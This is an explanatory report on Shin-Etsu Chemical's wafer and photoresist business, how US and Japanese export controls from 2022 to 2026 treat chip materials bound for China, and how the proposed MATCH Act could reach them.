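# Shin-Etsu Chemical, chip materials and Japan's export controls on China

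## What Shin-Etsu sells, and the US chip controls of 2022 and 2023

Shin-Etsu Chemical is a Japanese chemical company and one of the main suppliers of materials for making computer chips. Its best-known chip product is the silicon wafer, a thin, polished disc of pure silicon on which chipmakers build circuits. It also sells photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid that chipmakers spread on the wafer to print circuit patterns. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and in July 2023 Japan began to require licences for exporting 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. The Japanese rules largely left out wafers and photoresists, but the United States later asked Japan to restrict photoresists too.

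### The company and its rivals

Shin-Etsu began in 1926 as a fertiliser maker, and chip materials are still only part of its business. It had sales of ¥2.57 trillion in the year to March 2026, according to its annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2026). Shintech, an American subsidiary that makes PVC plastic, brought in about 30% of sales. The company has made silicon for chips since 1960 and photoresists since 1992.

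Shin-Etsu Chemical's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) ranks the company first in the world in silicon wafers, based on its own research, but gives no percentage. The closest figure is a combined market share of 53% for Shin-Etsu and its Japanese rival SUMCO, from *Japan's Strategic Comeback in the Global Chip Race* (2025), a study by the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO). The other large makers are GlobalWafers of Taiwan, SK Siltron of South Korea and Siltronic of Germany. Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) estimates that all five together meet roughly 75% of world demand, and its *Investor Presentation* (2026) bases the same figure on revenue in the first three quarters of 2025. The 53% and 75% figures are counted differently, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of the smaller three's share. The wafer business is much smaller than the chip industry that depends on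 it, at $11.4 billion against $786 billion in 2025, according to the presentation.

Shin-Etsu ranked itself second in photoresists in 2022. Its main rivals, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical, are also Japanese. Murashige (2023), in *Trends in High-End Photoresists*, an analysis for Mizuho Bank, describes them as latecomers to a product that Kodak developed in the 1950s and attributes their survival to better technology. The market is most concentrated in photoresist for EUV, the shortest-wavelength light in commercial use. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu together hold about 90% of that market, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today, which cites the research firm QYResearch. The article is undated but seems to come from early 2026, so the share would be for 2025.

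Shin-Etsu also supplies makers of photomasks, the plates that hold a circuit pattern. It sells them synthetic quartz, mask blanks (coated plates with no pattern yet) and pellicles, thin transparent films that keep dust off the finished mask. It ranked itself second in advanced mask blanks in 2022. Hoya, another Japanese company, leads in blanks for EUV, according to Digital Today. Shin-Etsu's 2026 table of main products does not list dichlorosilane, a gas chipmakers use to deposit thin films containing silicon, but the gas is relevant here because of China's trade measures against Japanese suppliers.

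### One wafer through the printing cycle

A factory builds a chip in layers, and most layers go through the same cycle. Suppose engineers want a pattern of silicon nitride, an insulator, on a wafer. They first need a continuous film of it. In a hot furnace, dichlorosilane reacts with ammonia:

3 SiH₂Cl₂ + 4 NH₃ → Si₃N₄ + 6 HCl + 6 H₂

The nitride settles on the wafer, and the other products leave as gas.

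To coat the wafer, a machine then drips photoresist onto its centre and spins it at high speed, which spreads the liquid into an even film. In the exposure step, a lithography machine projects light through the photomask onto the film (an EUV machine reflects the light off the mask instead). Most photoresists contain a polymer and a compound that releases acid where light strikes it. The factory then heats the wafer, and the acid breaks bonds in the polymer. One acid molecule can break many bonds, so the exposure needs only a little light.

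A developing liquid then reveals the pattern by washing away the exposed parts of a positive photoresist, the usual kind today. With a negative photoresist, the exposed parts harden and the rest washes off. The remaining photoresist protects the nitride beneath it during etching, when a gas or liquid removes whatever is uncovered. The factory then strips off the leftover photoresist and sends the wafer on to its next layer. An advanced chip goes through dozens of these cycles, and unlike the silicon, the photoresist does not stay in the finished product.

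How fine a pattern can be depends on the light. The Rayleigh equation gives the smallest detail R that a machine can print:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ stands for everything else in the process. The table uses a k₁ of 0.3 and NA values typical of good machines (0.93, 1.35 and 0.33).

| Light | Wavelength | Energy of one photon | Smallest detail in one exposure |
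|---|---|---|---|
| KrF | 248 nm | 5.0 eV | about 80 nm |
| ArF | 193 nm | 6.4 eV | about 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 92 eV | about 12 nm |

Each kind of light needs a photoresist with its own chemistry. The usual polymer in a KrF photoresist contains benzene rings, which absorb ArF light so strongly that hardly any reaches the bottom of the film, so makers of ArF photoresist use polymers without those rings. The reaction is different with EUV, because one photon has enough energy to knock electrons out of the polymer. These electrons lose energy in collisions until one sets off the acid-releasing compound. As Murashige explains, the acid then forms some way from where the photon landed, which blurs the pattern. EUV light is also weak, so makers have to add ingredients that raise the photoresist's sensitivity. Some makers are trying a different chemistry, using oxides of tin or hafnium, which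 absorb EUV well.

A factory without an EUV machine can still get below 43 nm by splitting one layer's pattern over several ArF exposures, a technique called multi-patterning, but the work is slower and more chips are faulty. Murashige points to reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was already shipping chips of the 7 nm generation in 2023, although China could not buy EUV machines. ("7 nm" is the name of a generation and does not measure any part of the chip.) Extra exposures generally require extra coats of photoresist, so keeping EUV machines out of China probably raises its demand for ArF photoresist.

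### How controlling a material differs from controlling a machine

A lithography machine can run for many years if someone supplies parts and service, so refusing to sell new ones limits a country's expansion but doesn't stop its existing factories. Factories use up photoresist, however, and must keep buying it. Stockpiling helps only briefly because the ingredients react slowly in the bottle and the photoresist spoils within months. A complete halt in supply would therefore soon affect China's existing production lines. Wafers keep longer, but factories also use them up as they make new chips.

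Chipmakers worldwide spent $73.2 billion on materials in 2025, $15.6 billion of it in China, according to the trade association SEMI. Murashige puts Japan's photoresist exports to China at 16,000 tons a year over the previous decade, using a customs category that also includes other photographic chemicals.

Buyers also can't change suppliers quickly, because a chipmaker tests each material in its own process before relying on it. Siltronic opened a wafer plant in Singapore in 2024, and its key customers there finished their approvals only in July 2025. A newcomer could expect a longer wait, since Siltronic already had decades of experience in the business.

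Because customers buy photoresist repeatedly, officials also have to make repeated decisions about exporting it. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) explains that Japanese law in principle requires a separate licence for each export of a controlled good. Companies with good internal checks can, however, get a licence that covers many shipments. An inspector can also visit a machine years after the sale, whereas photoresist will have been used and washed away by then.

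It is also hard to tell what a factory makes from the materials it buys. Smartphones, servers, cars, PCs and industrial equipment all used wafers in 2025, and no single use took more than 21% in Siltronic's breakdown. SEMI reports that AI processors and the memory beside them are now driving demand for 300 mm wafers, but many ordinary chips are made on wafers of that size too. The overlap is not complete, because the most advanced factories order flatter and purer wafers. ArF photoresist is harder to separate by use, because the same product can print a chip for a car or, through multi-patterning, a 7 nm-generation chip.

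EUV photoresist is the exception. It is useful only with EUV light, so a government could restrict it without affecting older chips. But Chinese chipmakers have no commercial EUV machines, so the restriction would do them little immediate harm. To have a substantial effect, a control would have to cover ArF photoresist, and perhaps KrF as well, which would also disrupt ordinary chip production.

It could also hurt the sellers. Murashige warns that Chinese companies cut off from imports might build their own supply chain and take market share from the Japanese. Murashige also sees a risk that larger ArF sales would leak technology, and recommends that Japanese makers earn what they can in the mid-range of the Chinese market while guarding their best products.

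### What the US rules restrict

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the first set of rules on 7 October 2022. BIS said the rules were meant to limit China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, build supercomputers and make its own advanced chips. It argued that China was using such technology for weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and for military decision-making with AI.

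Part of the package uses list control, which requires a licence for any good that meets a written technical description. BIS scored chips by multiplying the trillions of operations they perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, a chip for training AI, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800. But the 2022 description covered only chips that could also connect to other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and Nvidia soon offered China a version with the same processing power and slower connections.

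BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the connection test and added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area, so that sellers could not get around the rule by offering smaller chips in larger numbers. It also extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to more than 40 other countries, to stop resale through them, and lengthened the list of controlled chipmaking equipment.

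The rules also contain end-use controls, and these matter more for materials. An end-use or end-user control requires a licence because of a good's purpose or its recipient, even if the good is on no list. Under the 2022 rules an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to US jurisdiction if the exporter knows that it will help to make chips at an advanced factory in China. BIS defined such a factory by its products:

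- logic chips, which do the computing, of the 16/14 nm generation or finer, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated lines) of 18 nm or less
- NAND flash memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

"Any item" includes a plain wafer or a bottle of photoresist. The rules are slightly looser for an exporter who does not know what the factory makes, but that exporter still needs a licence for equipment and materials in the chip section of the US control list.

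The 2022 rules also barred Americans from helping to supply an advanced Chinese factory without a licence, even with foreign goods. In 2023 BIS exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in certain partner countries, including Japan, so the restriction no longer covers an American salesperson at a Japanese photoresist maker. BIS has since amended both sets of rules.

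### Whether US law reaches Japanese photoresist

The controls on goods apply only to those under US jurisdiction, meaning those that the US Export Administration Regulations cover. The regulations cover goods that are in the United States or come from there, and foreign goods with enough controlled American content, which for China usually means more than 25% of the good's value. The only other goods covered are certain ones made abroad with American technology or equipment, under the foreign direct product rule. BIS has written several versions of this rule, each for particular technologies, products and destinations or buyers. The October 2022 version for advanced computing, for instance, covers AI chips that a Taiwanese factory makes with American tools and sends to China.

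Photoresist that Shin-Etsu makes in Japan and ships directly to a factory in Shanghai normally falls outside US jurisdiction, so the control on "any item" does not apply to it, even if the buyer makes 7 nm chips. The photoresist is not of American origin. It may contain American ingredients, but only those that would themselves need a licence for China count towards the 25%, and common solvents and polymers generally do not. The advanced-computing version of the foreign direct product rule concerns chips and computers.

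BIS has written broader versions of the rule for Huawei and certain other companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. A Japanese supplier with American technology or equipment in its plant would have to check these broader versions before selling.

A product made in the United States is an American good even if the seller is Japanese-owned. Shin-Etsu has a subsidiary that makes silicon wafers in the United States. Sending one of those wafers to an advanced Chinese factory requires a US licence, while sending an identical wafer from one of the group's Japanese plants normally does not. The same applies to the metal oxide photoresist that Inpria, an American company owned by JSR, makes in the United States.

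The United States could try to extend the foreign direct product rule to more Japanese goods, or it could ask Japan to impose its own controls. After October 2022, it asked both Japan and the Netherlands to impose controls, as Nakagawa and colleagues recount. For most of what Shin-Etsu ships to China from Japan, the relevant export control list is that of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

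## Japan's 2023 controls: 23 kinds of equipment, few materials

### From the American request to the Japanese order

The US rules of October 2022 restricted American toolmakers' sales to China but left many Japanese and Dutch machines outside US jurisdiction. American companies complained that foreign rivals were taking their lost sales, according to comments sent to METI in April 2023 by the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a Japanese body that advises exporters. For several years China had bought more than 60% of its chipmaking equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, by DIGITIMES' count, so the three together could restrict its supply far more than the United States could alone.

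The United States asked Japan and the Netherlands to act, and in late January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding to curb equipment exports to China. They published no text, so it is unclear whether the understanding mentioned materials.

METI published a draft on 31 March 2023 and took comments until 29 April. It issued the final order on 23 May, and the order came into force on 23 July. The Dutch government announced its own controls on 30 June.

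Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the minister in charge of METI, presented the measure as Japan's own decision, saying that Japan had discussed it with allies, including the United States and the Netherlands, but was not following the American rules. But Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that Japan was aligning itself with the United States and had exports to China in mind. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) likewise traces the changes to talks among the three governments about restricting exports to China. The timing supports these two accounts, although the Japanese list differs from the American one.

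### A licence for every destination

Anyone who exports one of the 23 items from Japan needs METI's permission, wherever the buyer is, and the order does not mention China. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* uses this point to dispute press reports that the measure was aimed at China. TechHQ's *Japan announces restrictions on chip gear exports* quotes an unnamed Japanese official explaining the wide scope: "China is not the only risk out there." Japan does not generally control a foreign buyer's resale of a machine to another country, so METI's main chance to check is the first sale.

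Japanese export law has three layers. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires licences for sensitive exports, a cabinet order names broad categories of goods, and a METI ordinance gives the technical descriptions. Nakagawa and colleagues explain that the cabinet order already had a category for chipmaking equipment, so METI only had to amend its own ordinance. The amendment raised the number of equipment entries from 10 to 33. The new controls also cover parts and accessories for the machines, software designed for using them, and the technology needed to design or make them.

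The licensing procedure depends on the destination. For 42 countries and territories, exporters can use bulk licences, which cover many shipments. According to CISTEC's *半導体製造装置23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), METI started with the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral agreement on exports of arms and of civilian goods with military uses, then removed Russia and Japan and added Taiwan and Singapore.

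About 160 other countries, including China, do not get this treatment. Nishimura said exports to them would need individual licences, though Nakagawa and colleagues note that a company with an established customer there can apply for a narrower bulk licence for that customer alone. Nishimura also said the measure was not an embargo and that METI could approve a sale if it saw no risk of military use. Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* puts the maximum penalties for exporting without a licence at ten years in prison for a person and, for a company, ¥1 billion or five times the value of the goods, whichever is higher.

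METI's overview of the amendment (2023) describes the new items as a complement to Wassenaar. Japan did not wait for Wassenaar to adopt them. Russia is a member, and CISTEC points out that agreement had become difficult since the invasion of Ukraine.

### What is on the list

The 23 items fall into six groups. The table gives one example from each, with the thresholds in METI's order of 23 May 2023. METI has revised seven of the items, effective September 2024.

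| Group | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove polymer residue and copper oxide in a vacuum of 0.01 pascals or less and prepare the surface for copper |
| Deposition (laying down thin films) | 11 | Machines that use plasma to fill gaps less than 25 nm wide and more than 50 nm deep between metal lines with an insulator of relative permittivity below 3.3, leaving no voids |
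| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 | Machines that work in a vacuum of 0.01 pascals or less and make copper, cobalt or tungsten flow to close voids and seams |
| Lithography | 4 | Machines with a light source of 193 nm or longer for which 0.25 × wavelength ÷ NA is 45 or less |
| Etching | 3 | Wet etching machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines designed to inspect masks or mask blanks for EUV (no numerical threshold) |

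Most of these descriptions fit work on advanced chips. The etching threshold, for instance, matters for the newest transistors, which engineers make by etching away layers of silicon-germanium to leave thin sheets of silicon. But CISTEC understood that some of the machines also make older chips.

The list is also more than a copy of the American one. CISTEC compared the deposition group with 3B090, the US entry for deposition machines. One Japanese item, which has ten sub-entries, covered about 95% or more of the American entry. The other ten items in the group had no counterpart in that entry.

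The lithography group comes closest to Shin-Etsu's business. Besides the machines in the table, it includes machines that apply, bake or develop EUV photoresist, machines that make EUV pellicles, and the EUV pellicles themselves. A pellicle is a consumable, so the usual description of the list as "23 kinds of equipment" is slightly wrong. CISTEC asked METI whether coating machines that also handle ArF photoresist would fall outside the EUV entry. METI kept the wording, which covers machines designed for photoresist formulated for EUV.

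Shin-Etsu sells pellicles for KrF and ArF lithography, which the new entry does not cover. The best-known commercial supplier of EUV pellicles is another Japanese company, Mitsui Chemicals, and it is unclear whether Shin-Etsu sells any. Even if it does, it would lose few sales in China because of the entry, since chipmakers there have no commercial EUV machines.

Mask blanks, another Shin-Etsu product, are easy to misread into the list. The English table by Nakagawa and colleagues seems to include EUV mask blanks among the controlled goods. The Japanese text covers only the machines that inspect them. (Wassenaar has a separate entry for EUV mask blanks with a mirror coating of molybdenum and silicon, so those probably needed a licence already.)

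Japan "largely left out" materials in the sense that its 2023 amendment added one consumable, the EUV pellicle, but no photoresist, wafer or process gas. The amendment also left older entries in place, some of which cover materials.

### Photoresists and wafers on the older list

Japan copies the Wassenaar list into the same METI ordinance. A 2014 version on Japanese Law Translation, a government website, already listed two groups of photoresists used in chip lithography: positive photoresists designed for wavelengths of at least 15 nm but less than 245 nm, and photoresists of any type designed for wavelengths between 1 and 15 nm. Positive ArF photoresists (193 nm) and EUV photoresists (13.5 nm) therefore needed a licence in 2014, while KrF photoresists (248 nm) fell just outside the entry.

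The upper wavelength limit has since come down. Base's *ECCN 3C002*, a copy of the matching entry in the US list, covers positive photoresists for wavelengths "less than 193 nm". ArF photoresist, which is used at exactly 193 nm, falls outside that range.

There is good evidence that Japan made the same change before 2023. Its older entry for lithography machines used the 245 nm limit in 2014, but a 2026 guide on CISTEC's website gives the limit as 193 nm. The new lithography item of 2023 begins at exactly 193 nm, which makes sense only if the older entry already stopped there, because under the 245 nm limit every ArF machine would already have needed a licence. The photoresist limit very probably moved too, since it had matched the machine limit in 2014. Japan's dispute with South Korea, discussed below, also supports this.

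The 2014 list did not include plain silicon wafers, but it covered some special substrates, such as wafers carrying several crystal layers of different materials, and silicon carbide or gallium nitride with very high electrical resistance. A wafer coated with a listed photoresist also needed a licence. The gases in the electronics section included very pure hydrides of phosphorus, arsenic and antimony, but not dichlorosilane.

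Shin-Etsu's EUV photoresist was on the list well before July 2023, and the new order made no difference to its status.

### The South Korean precedent

Japan had already used the photoresist entry to restrict exports to South Korea. On 4 July 2019 METI withdrew bulk licences for exports of photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide to the country, so exporters had to apply for individual licences. METI cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls and a loss of trust. The South Korean government regarded the move as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

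The measure applied only to photoresists on the control list. It affected EUV photoresist, which Samsung needed for its newest production lines, but not ArF photoresist. This is further evidence that ArF photoresist was no longer on the list by 2019.

Trade slowed but did not stop. METI approved a first shipment of photoresist in August 2019, and in December it allowed bulk licences again for photoresist sales to established customers. It lifted the special requirements on all three materials on 23 March 2023, eight days before it published the draft list of 23 items.

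METI thus had the power to tighten licensing for exports of a listed photoresist to a single destination without a new law. The precedent does not fully cover ArF photoresist, because METI would first have to put it back on the list. But it could do so by amending its ordinance, as it did for the 23 items.

### Four goods and the list

Suppose four shipments leave Japan for a Chinese chip factory in late July 2023.

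One is an ArF immersion machine, which has water between the lens and the wafer and an NA of 1.35. The test in the order is the Rayleigh equation with k₁ set to 0.25, the theoretical limit for printing evenly spaced lines in one exposure:

0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36

The result is below 45, so the machine needs a licence. The older entry for lithography machines uses a multiplier of 0.35, which gives about 50, so the same machine does not need a licence under that entry. The change in the multiplier was enough to bring immersion machines under control. An ArF machine without water is still not caught by the new test, because the result drops to 45 only at an NA of about 1.07, and the NA of a lens working in air cannot exceed 1.

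The other three shipments are a plain 300 mm wafer, a bottle of ArF photoresist and a bottle of EUV photoresist.

| Good | Relevant entry | Licence under list control? |
|---|---|---|
| ArF immersion machine | New lithography item | Yes, since 23 July 2023 |
| Plain 300 mm silicon wafer | None | No |
| ArF photoresist | None (193 nm is not below 193 nm) | No |
| EUV photoresist | Older entry for 1 to 15 nm | Yes, as before |

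Photoresist is controlled according to the wavelength its maker designed it for, whether the factory makes car chips or AI processors.

An item marked "no" in the table can still need a licence under Japan's catch-all controls, which are based on end use and end user. CISTEC's account suggests that these controls were a light restriction on ordinary chip production in 2023, because an exporter generally needed a licence only if METI told it to apply for one.

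### Why so few materials

Neither Nishimura's statement nor METI's overview explains why ArF photoresist and wafers are missing from the list. METI said the list was meant to prevent military use of advanced chips and to take account of other countries' latest controls on chipmaking equipment. Nishimura added that Japan was highly competitive in such equipment and had a responsibility as a holder of the technology. A natural inference is that the list consists mostly of equipment because it was drawn up with other countries' equipment rules in mind.

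The American list had little on ArF photoresist for Japan to copy in any case. A separate entry, 3C992, reproduced in an annex from the insurer Standard Club, covers positive photoresists for wavelengths between 370 and 193 nm. That range includes both KrF and ArF, but the entry alone does not require a licence for China. The United States restricted those photoresists through its end-use control on advanced factories, and Japan chose not to adopt a similar control.

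CISTEC inferred that METI had deliberately controlled only chokepoints, meaning goods that China would struggle to get elsewhere, rather than everything useful for advanced chips. It welcomed this and preferred a list to the American end-use approach because exporters could more easily see what they had to do. The chokepoint argument fits wafers well, since Taiwanese, South Korean and German companies also make them, but it fits photoresists less well, because Japanese companies are so strong there that photoresists look like a chokepoint too.

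A more convincing explanation for not adding ArF photoresist to the list is that ordinary chip lines also use it, so a new entry would have required licences for a great many routine sales. This too is an inference, as is any commercial motive. Nishimura said only that companies expected the 23 items to have a limited effect on them. Murashige, a bank analyst, warned that restrictions could help Chinese photoresist makers. That is a reason for caution, but METI did not offer it as an explanation.

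## US requests for photoresist curbs and Japan's response, 2024 to 2026

### The request of March 2024

In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that the United States was pressing Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and South Korea to tighten their chip controls on China. Most of the pressure concerned equipment, especially spare parts and repairs for machines already in Chinese factories. But the United States also wanted Japanese companies to limit exports to China of chipmaking chemicals, including photoresist. The South China Morning Post's reprint of the story, *US calls for Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan to tighten chip curbs*, names JSR and Shin-Etsu as leading photoresist makers.

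Bloomberg's account relies on unnamed sources. Only one of them said that US Commerce Department officials had raised the issue in Tokyo, at a February meeting on export controls, and it is unclear whether those officials mentioned photoresist or only the wider push. Some of the sources said Japan wanted to assess its current curbs before considering tighter ones, a cool reply but not a refusal. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment had then been in force for about seven months. METI and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

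Reuters relayed the story without confirming it. In *US urges allies to tighten China's access to chip technology, Bloomberg reports*, Rajan attributes both the request and the reply to Bloomberg and adds that neither the Commerce Department nor METI had immediately responded. Bloomberg mentioned the push on chip chemicals again in April 2024, in an article that Fortune carried, but this is not independent confirmation because it comes from the same news organisation.

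Bloomberg did not specify which photoresists the Americans wanted Japan to restrict. EUV photoresist already needed a Japanese licence, so they probably meant ArF photoresist and perhaps KrF. It is also unclear whether they wanted a new licensing rule or an informal promise from the companies. Neither article mentions a request to restrict wafers, although the April one cites a South Korean institute's finding that Japan was the largest supplier of wafers to Chinese companies.

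### China's warning over equipment

Citing unnamed sources, Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment (*China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls*, Bloomberg, September 2024). Publicly, China's foreign ministry said only that it opposed efforts to politicise trade and draw other countries into a technology blockade.

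Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that China might cut off minerals needed to make cars, according to the same sources. The government took Toyota's view seriously, partly because the company had invested in the chip factory that Taiwan's TSMC was building in Kumamoto. China had taken a similar step in 2010, when it suspended rare earth exports to Japan after a clash in disputed waters. Toyota's spokesperson did not confirm the warning, and said the company was always considering how best to procure what it needed.

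Leonard and colleagues do not mention photoresist, so their article is not evidence that a Chinese threat stopped Japan from restricting its export. Japan would still have had reason to fear retaliation for such a restriction, because a halt in supply would quickly affect Chinese factories.

The United States could also threaten Japan with the foreign direct product rule, but Leonard and colleagues reported that it had so far refrained from using the rule against Japan. A senior US official preferred a diplomatic solution but would not rule out using it.

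### The US rules of December 2024

BIS, the US export control agency, issued its next large package of controls on 2 December 2024. The package created two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, one for certain chipmaking equipment going to China and the other for certain equipment going to particular companies on the Entity List. Both versions exempt exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries.

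Shin-Etsu's Japanese photoresist and wafers therefore stayed outside the new rules, which cover equipment and exempt Japan. The exemption did not apply to the group's American plants. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, and American-made wafers generally need a licence to go to any of them.

ChinaTalk's 2026 analysis *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* found that the United States had not substantively updated its chip controls since that package.

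### What Japan added to its list

Japan kept revising its own export control list. *Japan plans to curb exports of chips and quantum-computing tech* (Negishi, 2025) described a draft that added advanced chips, lithography equipment and coolers for quantum computers. The Chinese outlet TMTPost counted 21 new items. China's commerce ministry objected that the controls could destabilise supply chains, and reserved the right to respond.

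A second set of changes took effect in three phases from November 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Japan updates export control regulations* (2025).

| In force | Main changes | Photoresists or wafers named? |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2025 (as planned) | Advanced chips, lithography equipment, coolers for quantum computers | No |
| 15 November 2025 | Wording on spray dryers; exemptions for some temporary exports | No |
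| 14 January 2026 | Four more technologies that companies must report before transferring abroad | No |
| 14 February 2026 | Equipment for making peptides, special metal powders; revised descriptions of chips and other goods | No |

The table relies on summaries, which could omit a narrow change to a materials entry, such as one covering silicon for quantum chips. The United States added wafers with layers of isotopically enriched silicon to its own list in September 2024, and a similar entry would not cover ordinary wafers. Returning ArF photoresist to Japan's list would be a much bigger change, and there is no sign of it in either summary. The revisions therefore do not explain the rumours, covered in the next section, that Japan had stopped shipping photoresist to China.

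In January 2026, Japan added four technologies to its scheme for reporting transfers of know-how: quantum dots, two display materials, and flexible endoscopes and similar products. A company must tell METI before it transfers any of the 19 listed technologies abroad, and METI asks for a licence application only if their talks leave concerns unresolved. Photoresist seems to have been among the first ten technologies, which METI chose in 2024. If so, Shin-Etsu would have to report a plan to make photoresist in China, but it could still sell photoresist there without reporting each sale.

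In early 2025 METI also added 42 organisations to its list of foreign end users of concern, which then included about 110 in China. The list applies to any item with both civilian and military uses, including ordinary goods, so a photoresist or wafer sale could require extra checks, but only if the customer were on the list.

### How the MATCH Act would work

In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed to put a deadline on the negotiations with allies. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in the House on 2 April. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April. The House bill would work as follows:

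1. Within 60 days of enactment, US officials list the equipment and the Chinese factories to control. The equipment list centres on machines that China cannot make in large numbers at a comparable quality.
2. From the day of enactment, the United States asks each allied country that makes such equipment to adopt two controls. One would deny exports of the equipment to anywhere in China, except existing foreign-owned factories. The other would deny exports of all "applicable items" to the listed factories, and servicing of those items there.
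3. After 150 days, officials either certify to Congress that every such ally has adopted both controls or name the countries that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
4. The United States extends its own jurisdiction over exports from the named countries and imposes both controls itself.

The United States could lift its controls on a country that later complied, but would have to restore them if that country weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

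The bill applies to Japan because Japan makes chipmaking equipment. But the bill's control on listed factories covers more than equipment, so if Japan missed the deadline, the United States would also have to control some of Japan's other exports.

### Whether it reaches photoresist and wafers

The bill's reach depends mainly on the term "applicable item". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) defines it as any item that "is or can be made subject to the Export Administration Regulations". The definition expressly includes three kinds of foreign goods:

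- goods made with American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment derives from either
- goods with any controlled American content at all, compared with the usual threshold of 25% for China
- goods that contain chips, if American technology or equipment probably helped to make those chips

The last kind does not apply to photoresist or plain wafers, and controlled American content is probably uncommon in both. US controls could reach these products most broadly through the equipment in the plants that make them. Under existing US regulations, a plant's major equipment includes testing equipment that is essential to production. KLA, an American company, is a leading supplier of the machines wafer makers use to find tiny defects. Photoresist makers test their product by printing patterns with it and inspecting the results, often with American machines.

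Many of Shin-Etsu's Japanese wafers and photoresists would therefore probably qualify, although this could vary by plant. Even if a supplier managed to replace its American machines, US officials might be able to use the words "can be made subject" to claim jurisdiction on other grounds.

The bill covers factories in China that make advanced chips, except existing foreign-owned ones. It also covers every factory of the Chinese companies SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, whatever the factory makes. The bill extends to Chinese toolmakers and companies with joint ventures or research agreements with any of these. The table applies to cases where Japan has missed the deadline and the photoresist or wafer has the necessary American link.

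| Shipment from Japan | Barred? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ArF photoresist to a SMIC factory making 7 nm-generation chips | Yes | The bill covers all SMIC factories |
| Plain wafers to a Hua Hong factory making car chips | Yes | The bill covers all Hua Hong factories, including those for ordinary chips |
| ArF photoresist to Samsung's existing memory factory in Xi'an | Probably not | The factory is foreign-owned |
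| KrF photoresist to another Chinese maker of ordinary chips | No, unless it has ties to a covered company | The factory makes no advanced chips |

On this reading, the bill would go further than the reported 2024 request. It could stop sales of wafers as well as photoresist, and could also block sales to some factories that make only ordinary chips.

The bill would also cover some chip materials through its definition of controlled equipment, which includes "materials" that already need a US licence for a country of concern. EUV photoresist fits this definition, so the bill would tighten controls on it across China. KrF and ArF photoresists and plain wafers fit less clearly. A literal reading could include them, because nearly all American goods need a licence to go to Cuba, which is also a country of concern. But that reading would also include almost everything else a chip factory buys,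 which the drafters can hardly have intended.

The sponsors' public arguments for the MATCH Act focus on machines and do not mention photoresist or wafers. However, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, describes restrictions on "all items" under US jurisdiction for factories of the five companies, which supports the broad reading.

### The revised bill and its status in December 2026

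The broad definition of "applicable item" stayed in the bill through at least two revisions. Baumgartner's replacement text for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), kept the definition but gave allies 240 days instead of 150. It also replaced the policy of denying licences with a presumption of denial, which leaves officials some discretion. The committee amended the bill further and approved it on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50.

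In June, Baumgartner offered a version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) had the same 240-day deadline and definition. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted Baumgartner's amendment.

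On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the final defence package. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the MATCH Act was one of three such bills and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. This version again gives allies 150 days. Negotiators also dropped a ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so companies such as ASML, the Dutch lithography company, would instead need US permission to service them.

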